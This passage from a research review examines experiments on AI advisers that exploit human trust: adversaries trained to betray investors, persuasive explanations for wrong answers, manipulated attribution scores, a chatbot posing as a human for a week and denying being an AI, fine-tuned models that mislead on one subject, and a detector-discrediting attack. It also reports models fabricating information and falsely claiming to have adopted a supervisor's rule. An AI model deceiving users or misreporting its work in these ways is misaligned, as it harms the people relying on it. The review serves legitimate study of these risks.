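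The study is also a poor match for the central claim about a small late error. The attacker lied in most rounds, the stakes were no higher than before, and people could check its answers only by using their own knowledge and consulting each other. An experiment with one lie, a large stake and a way to look up the answer would have been closer to the clerk's case.

### Programs trained to exploit human habits

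In the quiz, the researchers imposed the honest phase, whereas Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, let their programs work out for themselves how to exploit people. They first trained a neural network to predict people's choices in a task played normally. A second program, the adversary, then practised against this network hundreds of thousands of times, which would be impossible with real people. Finally, the adversary played against new human participants.

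The best evidence on trust comes from the third of their three tasks, a repeated investment game in which people were the investors and the adversary was the trustee. In each of ten rounds, the investor receives 20 units and sends any part of them to the trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee returns 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the tripled sum. If an investor sends 10 units, the trustee receives 30. The investor gains 5 if the trustee returns half and loses 2.5 if it returns a quarter.

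Before training the adversary, Dezfouli and colleagues had 232 people play with a trustee that repaid random amounts. People generally invested more after a large repayment than after a small one. An adversary trained to maximize its earnings could therefore benefit from making large repayments at first.

Against 209 people, the adversarial trustee began with high repayments, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It also adapted to the investor. If someone sent only about a fifth of the money in the early rounds, it returned up to 75 percent to encourage them to send more. It earned significantly more than the random trustee, and more than another adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues had trained to even out the two players' earnings (p < 0.001).

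The article shows the earnings in a graph and gives no totals. In the supplement, Dezfouli and colleagues plot the simulated earnings of adversaries trained with different settings on a scale from 260 to 300 units, out of a possible 600, with each unit worth one cent. The adversary earned slightly less against people than in simulation. If it earned 280 units, the investor would have had to invest an average of at least 14 of the 20 units per round to finish with at least the 200 units available for never investing. The typical investor may therefore have lost money by trusting, but the published comparison is between trustees and doesn't establish this.

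This is better evidence for trust-building than the quiz provides, because nobody told the program to start honestly. Against the imitation person, generosity followed by betrayal was the most profitable plan the training found. It worked because an investor who trusts the trustee sends more money, so early good behaviour increases the amount at stake later. It probably would not have worked in the quiz, where trust could move points between players but not change the total, and points that left the AI went mostly to players who were also wrong.

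Unlike the clerk, the investor could see each repayment at once and had nothing to check, so the game does not test complacency. The comparison with a random trustee also does not isolate the value of early generosity, because the adversary did other things better too, such as keeping the whole of the last investment. Isolating it would require a second adversary with the same training that could not return more than 25 percent in the opening rounds.

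### Steering choices and timing the hard moments

The other two tasks don't involve trust in an adviser, but they are relevant to how an attacker might use a good record and time its attack. In one, people chose repeatedly between two squares, and some choices earned a cent. The adversary's goal was to make them prefer one particular square. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it could influence people only through the timing of the rewards. The 157 participants picked the target square 70 percent of the time.

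In simulations, this adversary usually began by rewarding the preferred square often. Once the simulated person had settled on that square, the adversary assigned rewards to the other square when the person was unlikely to choose it and see them. It also rewarded the preferred square less often, which barely weakened the person's habit of choosing it. The early rewards therefore let the adversary save later ones for winning the person back if they started choosing the other square.

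The attack lost much of its advantage when it relied on a poor model of the person. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary on human data and another against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each option from its rewards. The adversary trained on human data led the imitation person to the target choice 76 percent of the time, while the one trained against Q-learning did so only 58 percent of the time. Of the two quiz attackers, the one with the better model of the person was also more effective.

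In the remaining task, people had to press a key whenever a common symbol appeared and not press it when a rare one did. The rare symbol made up 10 percent of 350 trials. This adversary had no data on the individual participant and could only set the positions of the rare symbols in advance. It spread them out, with more towards the end, when people in the earlier data had made more mistakes. Participants made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random (p < 0.001).

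The attacker thus caused about 23 percent more errors through timing alone, with no more information than the invoice fraudster has. Dezfouli and colleagues explain that the gain is modest partly because putting all the rare symbols at the end, when people were most tired, would also have made them more alert. A fraudster who sends ten false invoices in the last week of the quarter likewise reaches staff when they are tired but risks putting them on guard.

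CSIRO (2021), the Australian research agency that led the work, quotes Dezfouli as calling it "theoretical", with "potentially quite staggering" implications. The participants were online workers playing for cents, which supports calling the work theoretical.

Newer studies with these tasks have concentrated on models. *Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (2025) puts language models through the two-square task and the investment game. *Attractor Inversion*, a 2026 conference paper by George, Iyer and colleagues, fits neural networks to behaviour in such tasks. The networks are small enough to inspect how each kind of outcome moves the modelled person towards one choice or the other. In the two-square task, the adversary significantly changed only the response to going unrewarded. If that holds for people, a manipulated user would react normally to success, and any sign of an attack would be in their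 reaction to going unrewarded.

### An experiment that would isolate trust-building

To make the missing comparison, researchers would randomly assign participants to one of two opening phases of equal length. One group would work with an accurate AI and the other would do the same tasks alone, so that both groups get equally practised and tired. Half of each group would then get an honest AI, and the other half an AI that attacks. The scores below are invented.

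| Opening phase | Score with honest AI | Score with attacking AI | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate AI | 55 | 39 | 16 |
| No AI | 52 | 41 | 11 |

The attack does harm in both rows. The 5-point difference between them is the harm due to trust-building, and it is the only number here that tests the claim that early accuracy makes the attack worse. The quiz provides something like the top row, but its honest score is projected.

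Both rows would need the same attack, with the same wrong answers to the same questions. A program that adapts to each person would give different wrong answers to people who trust it less, which would mix up the two effects again. A third opening phase with a mediocre AI would help separate the effect of accuracy from that of familiarity, since people may relax with any system they have used for a while.

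To test the later steps of the central claim, an experiment must also let participants check the adviser's answers. They could pay a few cents to look up an answer, and the experimenter would record each lookup. The attack could then be a single wrong answer, given on a question worth the same as each earlier one for some participants and twenty times as much for others. This would show whether people who stop checking small questions still check the large one. Half the participants might learn the right answers only at the end.

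The housing-search experiment used part of this design but had no attacker. The effect of early accuracy was gone by the third session, so an experiment with an attacker would need to run long enough to test whether the effect disappears there too.

It would also need many more people than the quiz, which had 25 teams divided between two attackers. If half of the people without an honest phase accept the single wrong answer, and an honest phase raises that to 65 percent, the experiment needs about 170 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent threshold. Testing whether the effect changes with the stake would take several times as many.

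## Experiments on explanations and long conversations as ways to gain trust

The adviser in the quiz could only give an answer, and the players learned in the same round whether it was right. An assistant built on a language model can also explain its answers, and its users may never find out which ones were wrong. An attacker who controls the explanations might therefore win trust for a wrong answer without first building a good record. An attacker with more time might talk to someone for days before asking for anything. Researchers have tested both methods on people. They have also tested, without human participants, how well language models keep up a deception.

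### Wrong answers with persuasive explanations

In a 2026 study, Fan and colleagues gave each of 205 people 40 multiple-choice questions from a standard exam-style test for language models. Each question came with an AI's answer and a short explanation. Ten of the answers were correct and 30 were wrong, in random order. A language model, Llama 3.3, wrote all the explanations, with instructions to argue for whichever answer it received. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and gave a reason for each rating: the explanation, their own confidence in the answer, their attitude to AI, or something else.

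The main measure is the trust miscalibration gap:

gap = average trust with the adversarial explanation − average trust with the benign explanation

The adversarial explanation defends a wrong answer, and the benign explanation defends a correct one. A gap of zero means that people trusted wrong answers as much as correct ones, which is already a success for the attacker. A positive gap means that they trusted wrong answers more. Every answer came with an explanation, so the gap measures how poorly people distinguished wrong answers from correct ones, but not how much the explanations increased their trust.

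People cited the explanation as the reason for about 65 percent of their trust ratings. In those ratings, trust averaged 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for correct ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.253). When people relied on their own knowledge instead, trust averaged 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for correct ones.

The first pair of averages is so close partly because of how Fan and colleagues sorted the ratings. Someone who knows that an answer is wrong will probably give their own knowledge as the reason, so the explanation group is left with mostly cases where people didn't know. Over all ratings, the averages calculated from the published figures are about 4.4 for wrong answers and 4.8 for correct ones. People could therefore partly tell the difference, but not well enough to protect them. An attacker would also care most about questions whose answers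 people don't know.

The ratings measure trust but are weak evidence of reliance. The survey's sample question is about trust in the explanation, and someone can find an explanation well argued but still doubt the answer. Participants did not have to accept or reject anything, and they lost nothing by trusting a wrong answer. The survey warned anyone who left the page, and Fan and colleagues excluded nine people who left it more than five times. These measures kept participants attentive but also discouraged them from looking anything up.

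### Which wrong answers people trusted

Trust in wrong answers depended heavily on the question. The figure for correct answers to medium questions is calculated from the published regression.

| Questions | Wrong answer | Correct answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.69 | 4.98 | −1.29 |
| Medium | 4.79 | 4.88 | −0.09 |
| Hard | 4.73 | 4.53 | +0.20 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 | +0.34 |
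| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 | +0.51 |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 4.68 | 4.76 | −0.08 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 | −1.03 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 | −1.12 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 | −1.29 |

On easy questions, people marked wrong answers down by more than a point. On hard questions, they trusted wrong answers slightly more than correct ones, as they did in medicine and business. Fan and colleagues suggest that explanations in medicine and business can look factual and authoritative even when the answer is wrong, whereas in mathematics or law people can follow the reasoning and notice where it fails. This fits the earlier condition that an attack needs an error the user's remaining checks won't catch, because participants could check answers only against what they already knew.

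Fan and colleagues also varied the kind of reasoning, the evidence, the tone and the layout of the explanations. They conclude that the most persuasive explanations resemble expert communication, with citations or statistics and a neutral tone. Flattery and emotional appeals did worse in most subjects. The broad comparisons support this conclusion better than the ranking of the 126 individual combinations does. Combinations that used equations or proofs appeared only with questions in mathematics and logic, so each had few ratings. They fill half of the top ten places and all of the bottom ten, possibly by chance, since averages of few ratings are often extreme.

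Which groups seem most vulnerable depends on how vulnerability is defined. Participants who strongly trusted AI beforehand rated wrong answers at 4.61, a little above the overall average, and Fan and colleagues describe them as among the most vulnerable. But they rated correct answers at 5.78, so by the study's own measure they distinguished correct from wrong answers better than the other groups did. The youngest participants, aged 18 to 24, are a clearer case of vulnerability, with a gap of only −0.14 between the two ratings.

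### Little carryover between questions

The study also tested whether trust carried over from one question to the next. Trust ratings were 0.37 points higher when the current answer was correct than when it was wrong. They differed by 0.01 points depending on whether the previous answer was correct, which was not significant. Trust also fell by an average of 0.005 points per question (p = 0.007), or about 0.2 points over the whole session.

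This is evidence against strong carryover. If one sound explanation made people more receptive to the next, trust should have been noticeably higher after a correct answer than after a wrong one. An attacker facing these participants would have gained almost nothing by answering the previous question honestly. Frequent attacks would also have done little to limit later ones by driving users away, since thirty wrong answers in forty barely lowered trust.

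However, carryover had little chance to appear in the experiment. The central claim is about an error that follows a run of accurate results, but three quarters of the answers were wrong and the order was random, so only about 1 percent of wrong answers came straight after three correct ones. The published procedure also contains no mention of feedback on whether an answer was correct. Participants could only go by their own judgement, which was poor, so a correct answer often gave them no more reason for trust than a wrong one.

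The smoothing rule in the simulations gave the latest result a weight of 0.2. If participants saw correct answers as only 0.37 points better than wrong ones, a correct answer would raise trust on the next question by 0.2 × 0.37, or about 0.07 points. The margin of error on the study's comparison of explanation-based ratings was about 0.12 points either way. If the margin for the previous answer's effect was similar, the study could easily have missed an effect of 0.07 points. Its result therefore rules out a large effect in this setting, but not the carryover the simulations assume.

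In the betting experiment by Dhuliawala and colleagues, participants learned the result after every question, and five errors lowered their bets for the rest of the session. The two studies suggest that known outcomes affect later trust much more than unverified explanations do. The clerk's situation falls between these, because nobody confirms each payment, but a supplier who hasn't received the money will eventually complain.

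The small decline over the session is also hard to interpret. The wrong answers or the 45 minutes of exam questions could have caused it, and the study had no group that saw only correct answers, which would have separated the two. Participants' general trust in AI hardly changed. By the end, about 10 percent had gone from "somewhat trust" to "neutral", and about 11 percent had made the opposite change.

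A further analysis reports much larger effects, but it partly uses low ratings to predict low ratings, because Fan and colleagues count a rating of 1 to 3 as a detection and a rating of 5 to 7 as a non-detection. Average trust was 4.1 after one "detected" attack and nearly 2 after ten in a row, while it rose from 4.2 to above 5.8 over a streak of undetected ones. Suppose half the participants give low ratings 80 percent of the time, the other half 20 percent of the time, and these rates never change. The chance that the next rating is low is then 68 percent after one low rating and 79 percent after three, so trust appears to erode even though no participant has learned anything.

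Fan and colleagues interpret the rising line as a sign that benign explanations restore trust. But each participant was due to see only ten correct answers, scattered among thirty wrong ones, so the line can't show the effect of ten correct answers in a row. Most of those streaks must have included wrong answers that people happened to trust.

### Explanations chosen to steer a decision

Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, measured people's decisions directly. Each participant judged 15 cases in one of four tasks, deciding whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, whether a text was biased, or whether a text was toxic. For each case, an AI model gave a recommendation, along with scores showing how much each feature, such as a person's education or a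 word in the text, had supposedly contributed to the recommendation.

To build the attack, Li and Yin first collected decisions from 272 people who saw ordinary or randomly altered scores, and trained a small neural network to predict what a person would decide. It was right 65 to 79 percent of the time, depending on the task. Next they chose a target decision for each case. In the income task, the target was "above $50,000" for every man and "below" for every woman. Finally, a program started from random scores and adjusted them until the network predicted that a person would make the target decision.

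The program could not change the AI's recommendation and did not need access to the AI model. Its scores only had to add up to a total that agreed with the recommendation, so it could manipulate them in many ways. For example, +3, −1 and −1 have the same total as +0.4, +0.3 and +0.3, but the first set draws attention to a single feature. A payment assistant could similarly highlight the matching supplier name and amount in green and leave the account number plain.

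Li and Yin then compared 310 people who saw manipulated scores with about 600 who saw scores from LIME or SHAP, two standard methods for explaining a model's output. They measured unfairness as the difference in error rates between two groups. In the income task, for example, one measure compares how often people wrongly judged that women earned more than $50,000 with how often they made this mistake about men. Manipulated scores significantly increased the difference in false positives in the income and reoffending tasks (p < 0.05), and the difference in false negatives in the task on biased texts (p < 0.01). In each of these three tasks, only one of the two error measures changed significantly. The effect in the task on toxic texts was only marginally significant. Li and Yin show the size of the effects only in graphs.

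Participants rated the manipulated explanations about as highly as the ordinary ones for usefulness, transparency and several other qualities. The exception was the toxicity task, where people who saw manipulated scores trusted the AI significantly less than those who saw LIME scores. Li and Yin conclude that people generally didn't notice anything abnormal. The inference is reasonable, but they didn't ask in the survey whether the explanations looked suspicious, and each person saw only one kind, so had nothing to compare it to.

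The same method can also help people. When Li and Yin chose targets that combined the strengths of human and AI judgement, the manipulated scores made decisions more accurate in three of the four tasks. Again, people's ratings of the explanations did not differ significantly.

An attacker can change people's decisions while their trust stays the same. The attack depended on data about how people respond to explanations, which a dishonest operator could collect from a product's ordinary users. It did not depend on a good record, and the experiment did not examine whether one would have made the attack stronger.

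### A week of conversation with a hidden AI

The longest experiment on people concerns romance-baiting, a fraud that closely follows the build-then-exploit pattern. A scammer befriends someone online, builds trust over weeks or months, and then recommends a fake investment platform. Victims first see small gains, often with real withdrawals, and then come under pressure to invest far more. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked inside such operations, many of them trafficking victims. All 34 interviewees asked about AI from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. None described a fully automated scam.

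The researchers also tested whether a language model could build the trust by itself. They had 22 people chat on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. The participants believed both partners were people. One was a university staff member trained for six hours in the scammers' methods, and the other was a program built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The program made small typing mistakes, waited before replying, kept summaries of earlier days and sometimes restarted a conversation that had gone quiet. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

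| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Overall trust | Higher for the AI (p = 0.007) |
| Emotional trust | Higher for the AI (p = 0.004) |
| Perceived reliability | Not significantly different (p = 0.076) |
| Installed the app | 46% for the AI, 18% for the human |

With 22 participants, those percentages correspond to 10 and 4 people. Gressel and colleagues call the difference in compliance significant, but by an exact test for paired answers, it is significant at the usual 5 percent level only if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's. The requests also differed, since the human recommended a puzzle app and the AI recommended a productivity app, which some participants may have found more useful.

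The results for trust are stronger, though the human partners were a weak comparison. They chatted as part of their normal work and lacked a real scammer's experience and desperation. Participants sent 70 to 80 percent of their messages to the AI, and several praised it as a good listener. The AI may have gained more trust mainly by being more attentive, which would also help in a real scam.

The experiment shows that an AI can be the attacker, but the participants thought they were getting to know a person. It does not show that people would trust a system they know to be an AI in the same way. The clearest gains were in emotional trust and a sense of connection. There was weaker evidence for a difference in perceived reliability, which is closer to what a clerk needs to believe about a payment assistant.

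The experiment can't show what the week of conversation contributed either. Gressel and colleagues measured trust towards each partner only at the end, and every partner made the request on the seventh day. As in the quiz, there was no comparison group without the build-up. Installing a harmless app also risks far less than investing savings, so the 46 percent figure is weak evidence of how many people would hand over money.

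The conversations do show that a relationship can survive signs of trouble. The AI sometimes forgot a participant's name or introduced itself again, and people accepted excuses such as being forgetful that day. Some suspected an AI, but nearly all of them decided that it was human. After the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants identified the right one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. The task had also become much easier, because participants now knew that one of their two partners was an AI. Either way, the conversations contained clues that participants had explained away when they had no particular reason to suspect a machine.

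Asking the AI directly would not have helped. In a separate test, Gressel and colleagues gave three commercial models the same instructions to pose as a person, then asked each one whether it was an AI, using five versions of the question 20 times apiece. None of the models ever admitted it.

Attempts to build trust are also hard to spot from individual messages, because friendly messages are harmless on their own. The researchers tested three widely used content filters on 250 artificial romance-baiting conversations that stopped before any request for money. The filters flagged few of them, and every flag was a false alarm, such as a friendly joke classed as harassment. By contrast, one filter, Llama Guard 3, caught 98 percent of artificial tax scams, which contain open threats and demands.

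### Whether models can keep a deception going

A long deception also requires the model to remember its lies and repeat them. Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2025) tested this without human users in *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks*. They told several models from 2024 to mislead the user on trivia, translation and mathematics, then changed the subject and returned to the original question. An answer counted as deceptive if it was wrong and the model could normally answer the question correctly.

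With the instruction in its system prompt (the operator's hidden instructions), OpenAI's o1 gave a deceptive first answer 71 percent of the time. It deceived again in 91 percent of the follow-ups, and 75 percent of those second answers were consistent with the first. Multiplied together, these rates imply that about 48 of every 100 attempts produced a lie that stayed consistent across both answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 gave deceptive first answers more often but deceived again less than 9 percent of the time, so at most 5 of every 100 attempts produced a consistent lie. When GPT-4o deceived twice, its answers were fairly consistent. A user of the less consistent models could have exposed many lies by asking again later, if they noticed that the answer had changed.

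Another experiment suggests a way to exploit trust that doesn't depend on timing. Vaugrante and colleagues fine-tuned four models on 1,500 questions and answers about five subjects, with misleading answers for only one subject.

| Model | Deceptive on the chosen subject | Deceptive on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65% | 3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 92% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 45% | 4% |

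Someone who tests such a model on geography and music may come to trust it on history, where it misleads. The attacker doesn't have to wait, because the model can build a good record on some subjects while it misleads on another. This works only if the user's trust, like the clerk's, has low functional specificity.

The experiment shows that a compromised supplier could build such a model, but nobody tested whether people believed the wrong answers. Fine-tuning also had side effects that might reveal the attack. The models' answers became unusually short, and models trained on misleading trivia produced more offensive text on unrelated topics. Vaugrante and colleagues did not test whether the fine-tuned models' false answers stay consistent over a conversation.

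### A simulated supervisor who loses trust

*LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a longer working relationship, in which one language model does 14 linked consulting tasks for a start-up and another supervises it. The worker gets up to three attempts at each task. Unexpected events, such as missing survey data or an investor who threatens to withdraw, add pressure. After every attempt, the supervisor gives feedback and updates its trust on a scale from −1 to 1, starting at 0. When all the tasks are finished, a third model reads the whole record and marks where the worker deceived the supervisor.

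Nobody told the worker to deceive, unlike in the tests by Vaugrante and colleagues. Across 11 models from 2024 and 2025, with 20 runs each, the share of interactions marked as deceptive ranged from 21 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79 percent for an early version of DeepSeek V3. Most of the deception was made-up information. In one case, the supervisor repeatedly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to cite its sources precisely. The model claimed to have adopted the rule but kept citing them wrongly.

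Models that deceived more ended up with less trust. The supervisor's trust in DeepSeek V3 averaged below −0.75. This is consistent with the self-limiting loop, but poor work may have lowered the supervisor's trust as much as deception did, since its satisfaction with the work fell in the same pattern. A lie that the supervisor believed would also have left its trust intact or even raised it, and an average over whole runs can't separate such lies from the ones that failed.

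Xu and colleagues also tested whether an auditor needs the whole record to find deception. An auditor with the full history found 7.1 percent more deceptive cases than one that saw only the step after each event. At most 12.6 percent of those extra cases involved subtle omissions or misstatements several turns after the event, so the full history added fewer than one such case for every 100 that the other auditor found. This is weak support for the idea that a large share of deception is visible only over time, though a model that tried to gain trust before deceiving might behave differently.

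The simulated supervisor also differs from the clerk, who can stop opening the supplier file, because the program makes it evaluate every attempt, however good the earlier work was. The simulation can therefore show how a language model's stated trust responds to bad work, but not whether people check less after seeing good work.

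## Attacks meant to make users abandon a good system

The simulated supervisor lost trust in models that did poor work, as a supervisor should. An adversary can exploit this reaction by briefly making a good system perform badly. If users then stop relying on the system, they make more mistakes on later tasks, even if the adversary does nothing more.

Suppose the payment assistant makes a mistake in 1 in 200 payments, while the clerk, typing payments by hand, makes one in 1 in 50. Over 5,000 payments a year, that is 25 mistakes with the assistant and 100 without it. Someone who persuades the firm to give up the assistant causes 75 extra mistakes a year, all of which look like ordinary typing errors. The attack does harm only if the assistant is better than the clerk. If the assistant is worse, the attack helps the firm, as the early attack did in the timing simulations.

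An adversary who wants users to abandon a good system needs them to notice errors, unlike an invoice fraudster, who wants errors to go unnoticed. The adversary also has to know which errors lower reliance most, and researchers have tested this on people.

### Wrong labels on easy birds

In *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making* (2023), Lu, Li and colleagues had 225 online workers sort photographs of birds into nine categories, such as sparrow and gull. Participants chose a category for each photograph, then saw an AI model's prediction and gave a final answer. Without interference, the model was right on 96 percent of test images.

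Each session had 26 photographs. Lu and colleagues attacked five of the first 16 by adding faint noise that made the model predict a wrong category of their choice. A participant might see an ordinary photograph of a gull that the AI called a sparrow. The last ten were not attacked, and the model was right on all of them. The researchers used these ten to measure how much people still relied on the model.

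The researchers attacked five random photographs for some participants and, for others, the five where people were most likely to be sure of their own answer. To find these easy photographs, they had 179 other people label birds without help and recorded how many gave the most common answer. They then trained a second model to predict whether an image was easy, and it was right 87 percent of the time. They also varied the error, which was either a random wrong category or the one that the bird resembled least, according to the network.

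Lu and colleagues expected attacks on easy photographs to do more damage because people judge an AI partly by whether it agrees with them when they feel sure. The published procedure mentions no feedback on the right answers, so participants had little else to judge the AI by. A clerk who knows the office rent would notice if an AI assistant got it wrong, but might miss the same error on an unfamiliar supplier's invoice.

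| Measure | Attacks on easy photographs, compared with random ones |
|---|---|
| Share of final answers that matched the AI's | Lower (p = 0.031) |
| Reported trust at the end | Lower, but only marginally significant (p = 0.07) |
| Share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the AI's answer | No significant difference |

The kind of error made no significant difference. Lu and colleagues suspect that the network's measure of similarity doesn't match people's, so the label the network ranks as least plausible may look no worse to a person than any other wrong label.

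The choice of photographs had a small effect on reliance, accounting for about 2 percent of the variation between people (eta squared = 0.021). If scores were roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen person who saw attacks on easy photographs would have had about a 58 percent chance of relying on the AI less than a randomly chosen person from the other group.

The AI was right on all ten of the final photographs, so anyone who matched its answer was also right. The first row of the table therefore shows actual harm, because people who had seen the AI fail on easy birds gave fewer correct answers after the attacks had stopped. Someone working without the AI would probably get at least three of the ten wrong, since at most two thirds of the unaided people had agreed on any answer for each photograph.

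It is less clear that lost trust caused the harm. A person who recognises the bird can give the same answer as the AI without relying on it. The switching measure excludes those cases by using only photographs on which a person first disagreed with the AI, and it showed no significant difference. With fewer photographs, it may have missed a real effect. But participants who saw familiar birds mislabelled may also have begun to doubt their own knowledge, which would lower their scores even if their trust in the AI had not changed.

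The experiment also had no group without attacks, so it can show which photographs are better to attack, but not how much either attack lowered reliance. The comparison probably understates how much the choice of task matters. Half of the first 16 photographs were easy, so five random attacks would hit two or three easy ones on average. Comparing with a group attacked only on hard photographs would have given a sharper contrast.

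### A program that chooses when to attack

Every attack may have drawbacks for the attacker, such as a higher risk of exposure. Lu and colleagues therefore designed a program that decides before each task whether an attack is worth its drawbacks. The decision depends on how much the person currently trusts the AI. The program can't observe this trust, so it uses a hidden Markov model to estimate it.

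The model comes from the income experiment by Li and colleagues, who belong to the same research group. They tried two to six levels of trust and settled on three. A person can move between levels after each task and accepts advice more often at some levels than at others. The fitting procedure doesn't show which level means high trust, so the researchers named the levels afterwards by how often people at each one accepted advice.

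In the version for attackers, movement between trust levels and the chance of acceptance both depend on whether people tend to be confident about the task and whether the attacker has tampered with it. The program learns these probabilities from records of past tasks. It can then infer a new person's trust from what they accept and reject.

In an invented example with two levels, people accept correct advice 90 percent of the time at high trust and 40 percent of the time at low trust. The attacker thinks there is a 0.8 probability that the clerk's trust is high. The clerk then rejects a correct suggestion, which lowers that probability to

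(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.4

The full program also allows for the chance that trust has changed since the previous task. The attacker's payoff is

utility = wa × acceptances + wr × rejections − c × attacks

where wa and wr are the values of one acceptance and one rejection, and c is the cost of one attack. In their tests, Lu and colleagues set wa at 0 and wr at 0.5, and varied c from 0 to 0.3.

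Before each task, the program compares attacking with not attacking. For each option, it adds the expected payoff on that task to the best expected payoff on the following one, accounting for what the person's acceptance or rejection would reveal about their trust. The program has information about the coming task but not later ones, so it assumes an even chance that the person will be confident about the following task. The calculation grows exponentially with the number of tasks, so the program looked only two tasks ahead in the tests.

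Such a short horizon suits an attacker who wants quick rejections better than one who wants people to abandon the system. Suppose an attack raises the chance of rejection by 10 percentage points on each of the next ten tasks. On average, it causes one extra rejection, worth 0.5. The program counts only the first two tasks, so it scores the attack at 0.1, which is too little to offset a penalty of 0.2 for attacking.

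The payoff formula also wrongly rewards the attacker with 0.5 when a user avoids a mistake by rejecting an answer the attacker corrupted. Only rejecting correct answers causes the kind of harm seen in the 75 extra payment mistakes.

### Tests on simulated people

Lu and colleagues evaluated the program only on simulated decision makers. In the first test, the simulated people followed a hidden Markov model fitted to the first 16 tasks of the bird experiment. The program learned from 500 of them and was then tested on 50 new ones, with 20 tasks each, in five repetitions. The researchers compared it with never attacking, always attacking, attacking half the tasks at random, and attacking whenever people were likely to be confident.

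The program did about as well as always attacking when the cost of an attack was low, and about as well as never attacking when the cost was very high. At moderate costs, it did better than every rival method. It also did well when each attack raised the cost of the next by 5 percent. This is reasonable evidence that the planning works, but the simulated people were built on the same form of model that the program used to represent them. Real people may react to attacks in ways that this form of model doesn't allow for.

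The second test used two invented types of people. The acceptance rates below are from the study, and the gain is half the fall in acceptance.

| Person | Task | Accepts without attack | Accepts with attack | Gain before cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | Confident | 40% | 30% | 0.05 |
| Sceptical | Not confident | 20% | 10% | 0.05 |
| Willing | Confident | 90% | 20% | 0.35 |
| Willing | Not confident | 80% | 60% | 0.10 |

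When each attack carries a penalty of 0.2, attacking is worthwhile only if the person is willing and feels sure about the task. An attacker who targets every task that people feel sure about, regardless of the person, wastes attacks on sceptics. The program can avoid this by using early rejections to tell sceptics from willing people, and it again outperformed all its rivals.

However, in this test the chance of acceptance depends only on the person and the current task. An attack doesn't affect later decisions, so nobody can lose trust. The program's success shows that it can choose worthwhile targets, but not that it can make people give up a good system.

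The underlying model may also not suit the bird task. Li and colleagues caution that their model may not apply when people don't learn right away whether the AI was correct, which seems to have been the case in that task.

Their income data suggest one way trust recovers. People at the lowest level of trust who had just rejected a piece of advice were 12 percentage points less likely to stay at that level if the advice had been right than if it had been wrong. Trust can recover this way only if people keep seeing the advice after they stop following it. A firm that has uninstalled its payment assistant never finds out what the assistant would have got right, so its distrust could last much longer than that of participants who had to look at every prediction.

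### False alarms in the cockpit

Warning systems are a natural target for this kind of attack because people can often turn them down or switch them off. *Notes On The Design Of An Internet Adversary* describes a "Nuisance" adversary who discredits a security system by constantly setting off its intrusion alarms. The alarms themselves do no damage, but administrators may disable or ignore them, which makes a different attack easier.

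Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues tested false alarms on 30 airline pilots in a flight simulator (*Safety vs. Security*, 2019; published in 2020 as *A View from the Cockpit*). One attack imitated radio signals from aircraft that weren't there. An airliner's collision-avoidance system first announces nearby traffic and then, if another aircraft comes too close, orders the pilot to climb or descend. Pilots must follow such an order within seconds. They can set the system to announce traffic without giving orders, or put it on standby, which stops all warnings.

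The simulated attacker tried to set off ten alerts per flight. Twenty-six of the 30 pilots turned off the orders, after an average of 4.5 alerts, and 11 ended the flight with the system on standby. Of the four who left the system fully on, three suspected that the alerts were false but thought it too risky to turn the system down. The fourth didn't know this was possible.

Shortly before landing, another attack set off a false ground-proximity alarm, which tells the pilot to pull up. Twenty pilots broke off their first approach. Twelve pilots eventually switched the alarm off, and none of them said they would trust it later in the flight.

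This study is the most direct evidence that a short run of false alarms can make people abandon a valuable system. The participants were professionals, and they acted on their distrust instead of just reporting it on a questionnaire. But they knew the study was about cyberattacks, which may have made them quicker to suspect the alarms. The collision and ground-proximity systems are also conventional avionics, and people might react differently to an AI they find harder to understand.

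The pilots' distrust may have been justified. A system that keeps reporting phantom aircraft is unreliable for as long as the attack lasts, and each false order sends the plane off course, possibly towards real traffic. The danger is that a real aircraft approaches while the orders are switched off, or that the pilot leaves them off after the attack ends. Smith and colleagues tested neither, so the experiment covers only the first half of the Nuisance adversary's plan.

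An attacker who wants people to give up a particular system also needs them to blame that system. In a third attack, a false radio signal guided pilots towards the wrong end of the runway. All but one of the 26 who broke off their approach said they would not trust that signal on a second attempt, but some correctly blamed equipment on the ground and kept their trust in the aircraft.

### False alarms from an AI detector

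*RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) presents an attack meant to make people blame an AI detector. In its scenario, a website uses one model, the classifier, to label posts as acceptable or not, for instance to catch hate speech. A second model, the detector, looks for signs that someone has altered a post to fool the classifier. A human moderator checks each post the detector flags. If most flags seem to be false, the company may pay for a new detector or stop using one.

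The attack finds the word that the classifier depends on most and inserts another word beside it. It picks the new word from a language model's suggestions, choosing one that triggers the detector but leaves the classifier's label correct. If necessary, it repeats this elsewhere in the text. The moderator sees a correctly labeled post whose meaning hasn't changed, with a warning that someone has tampered with it.

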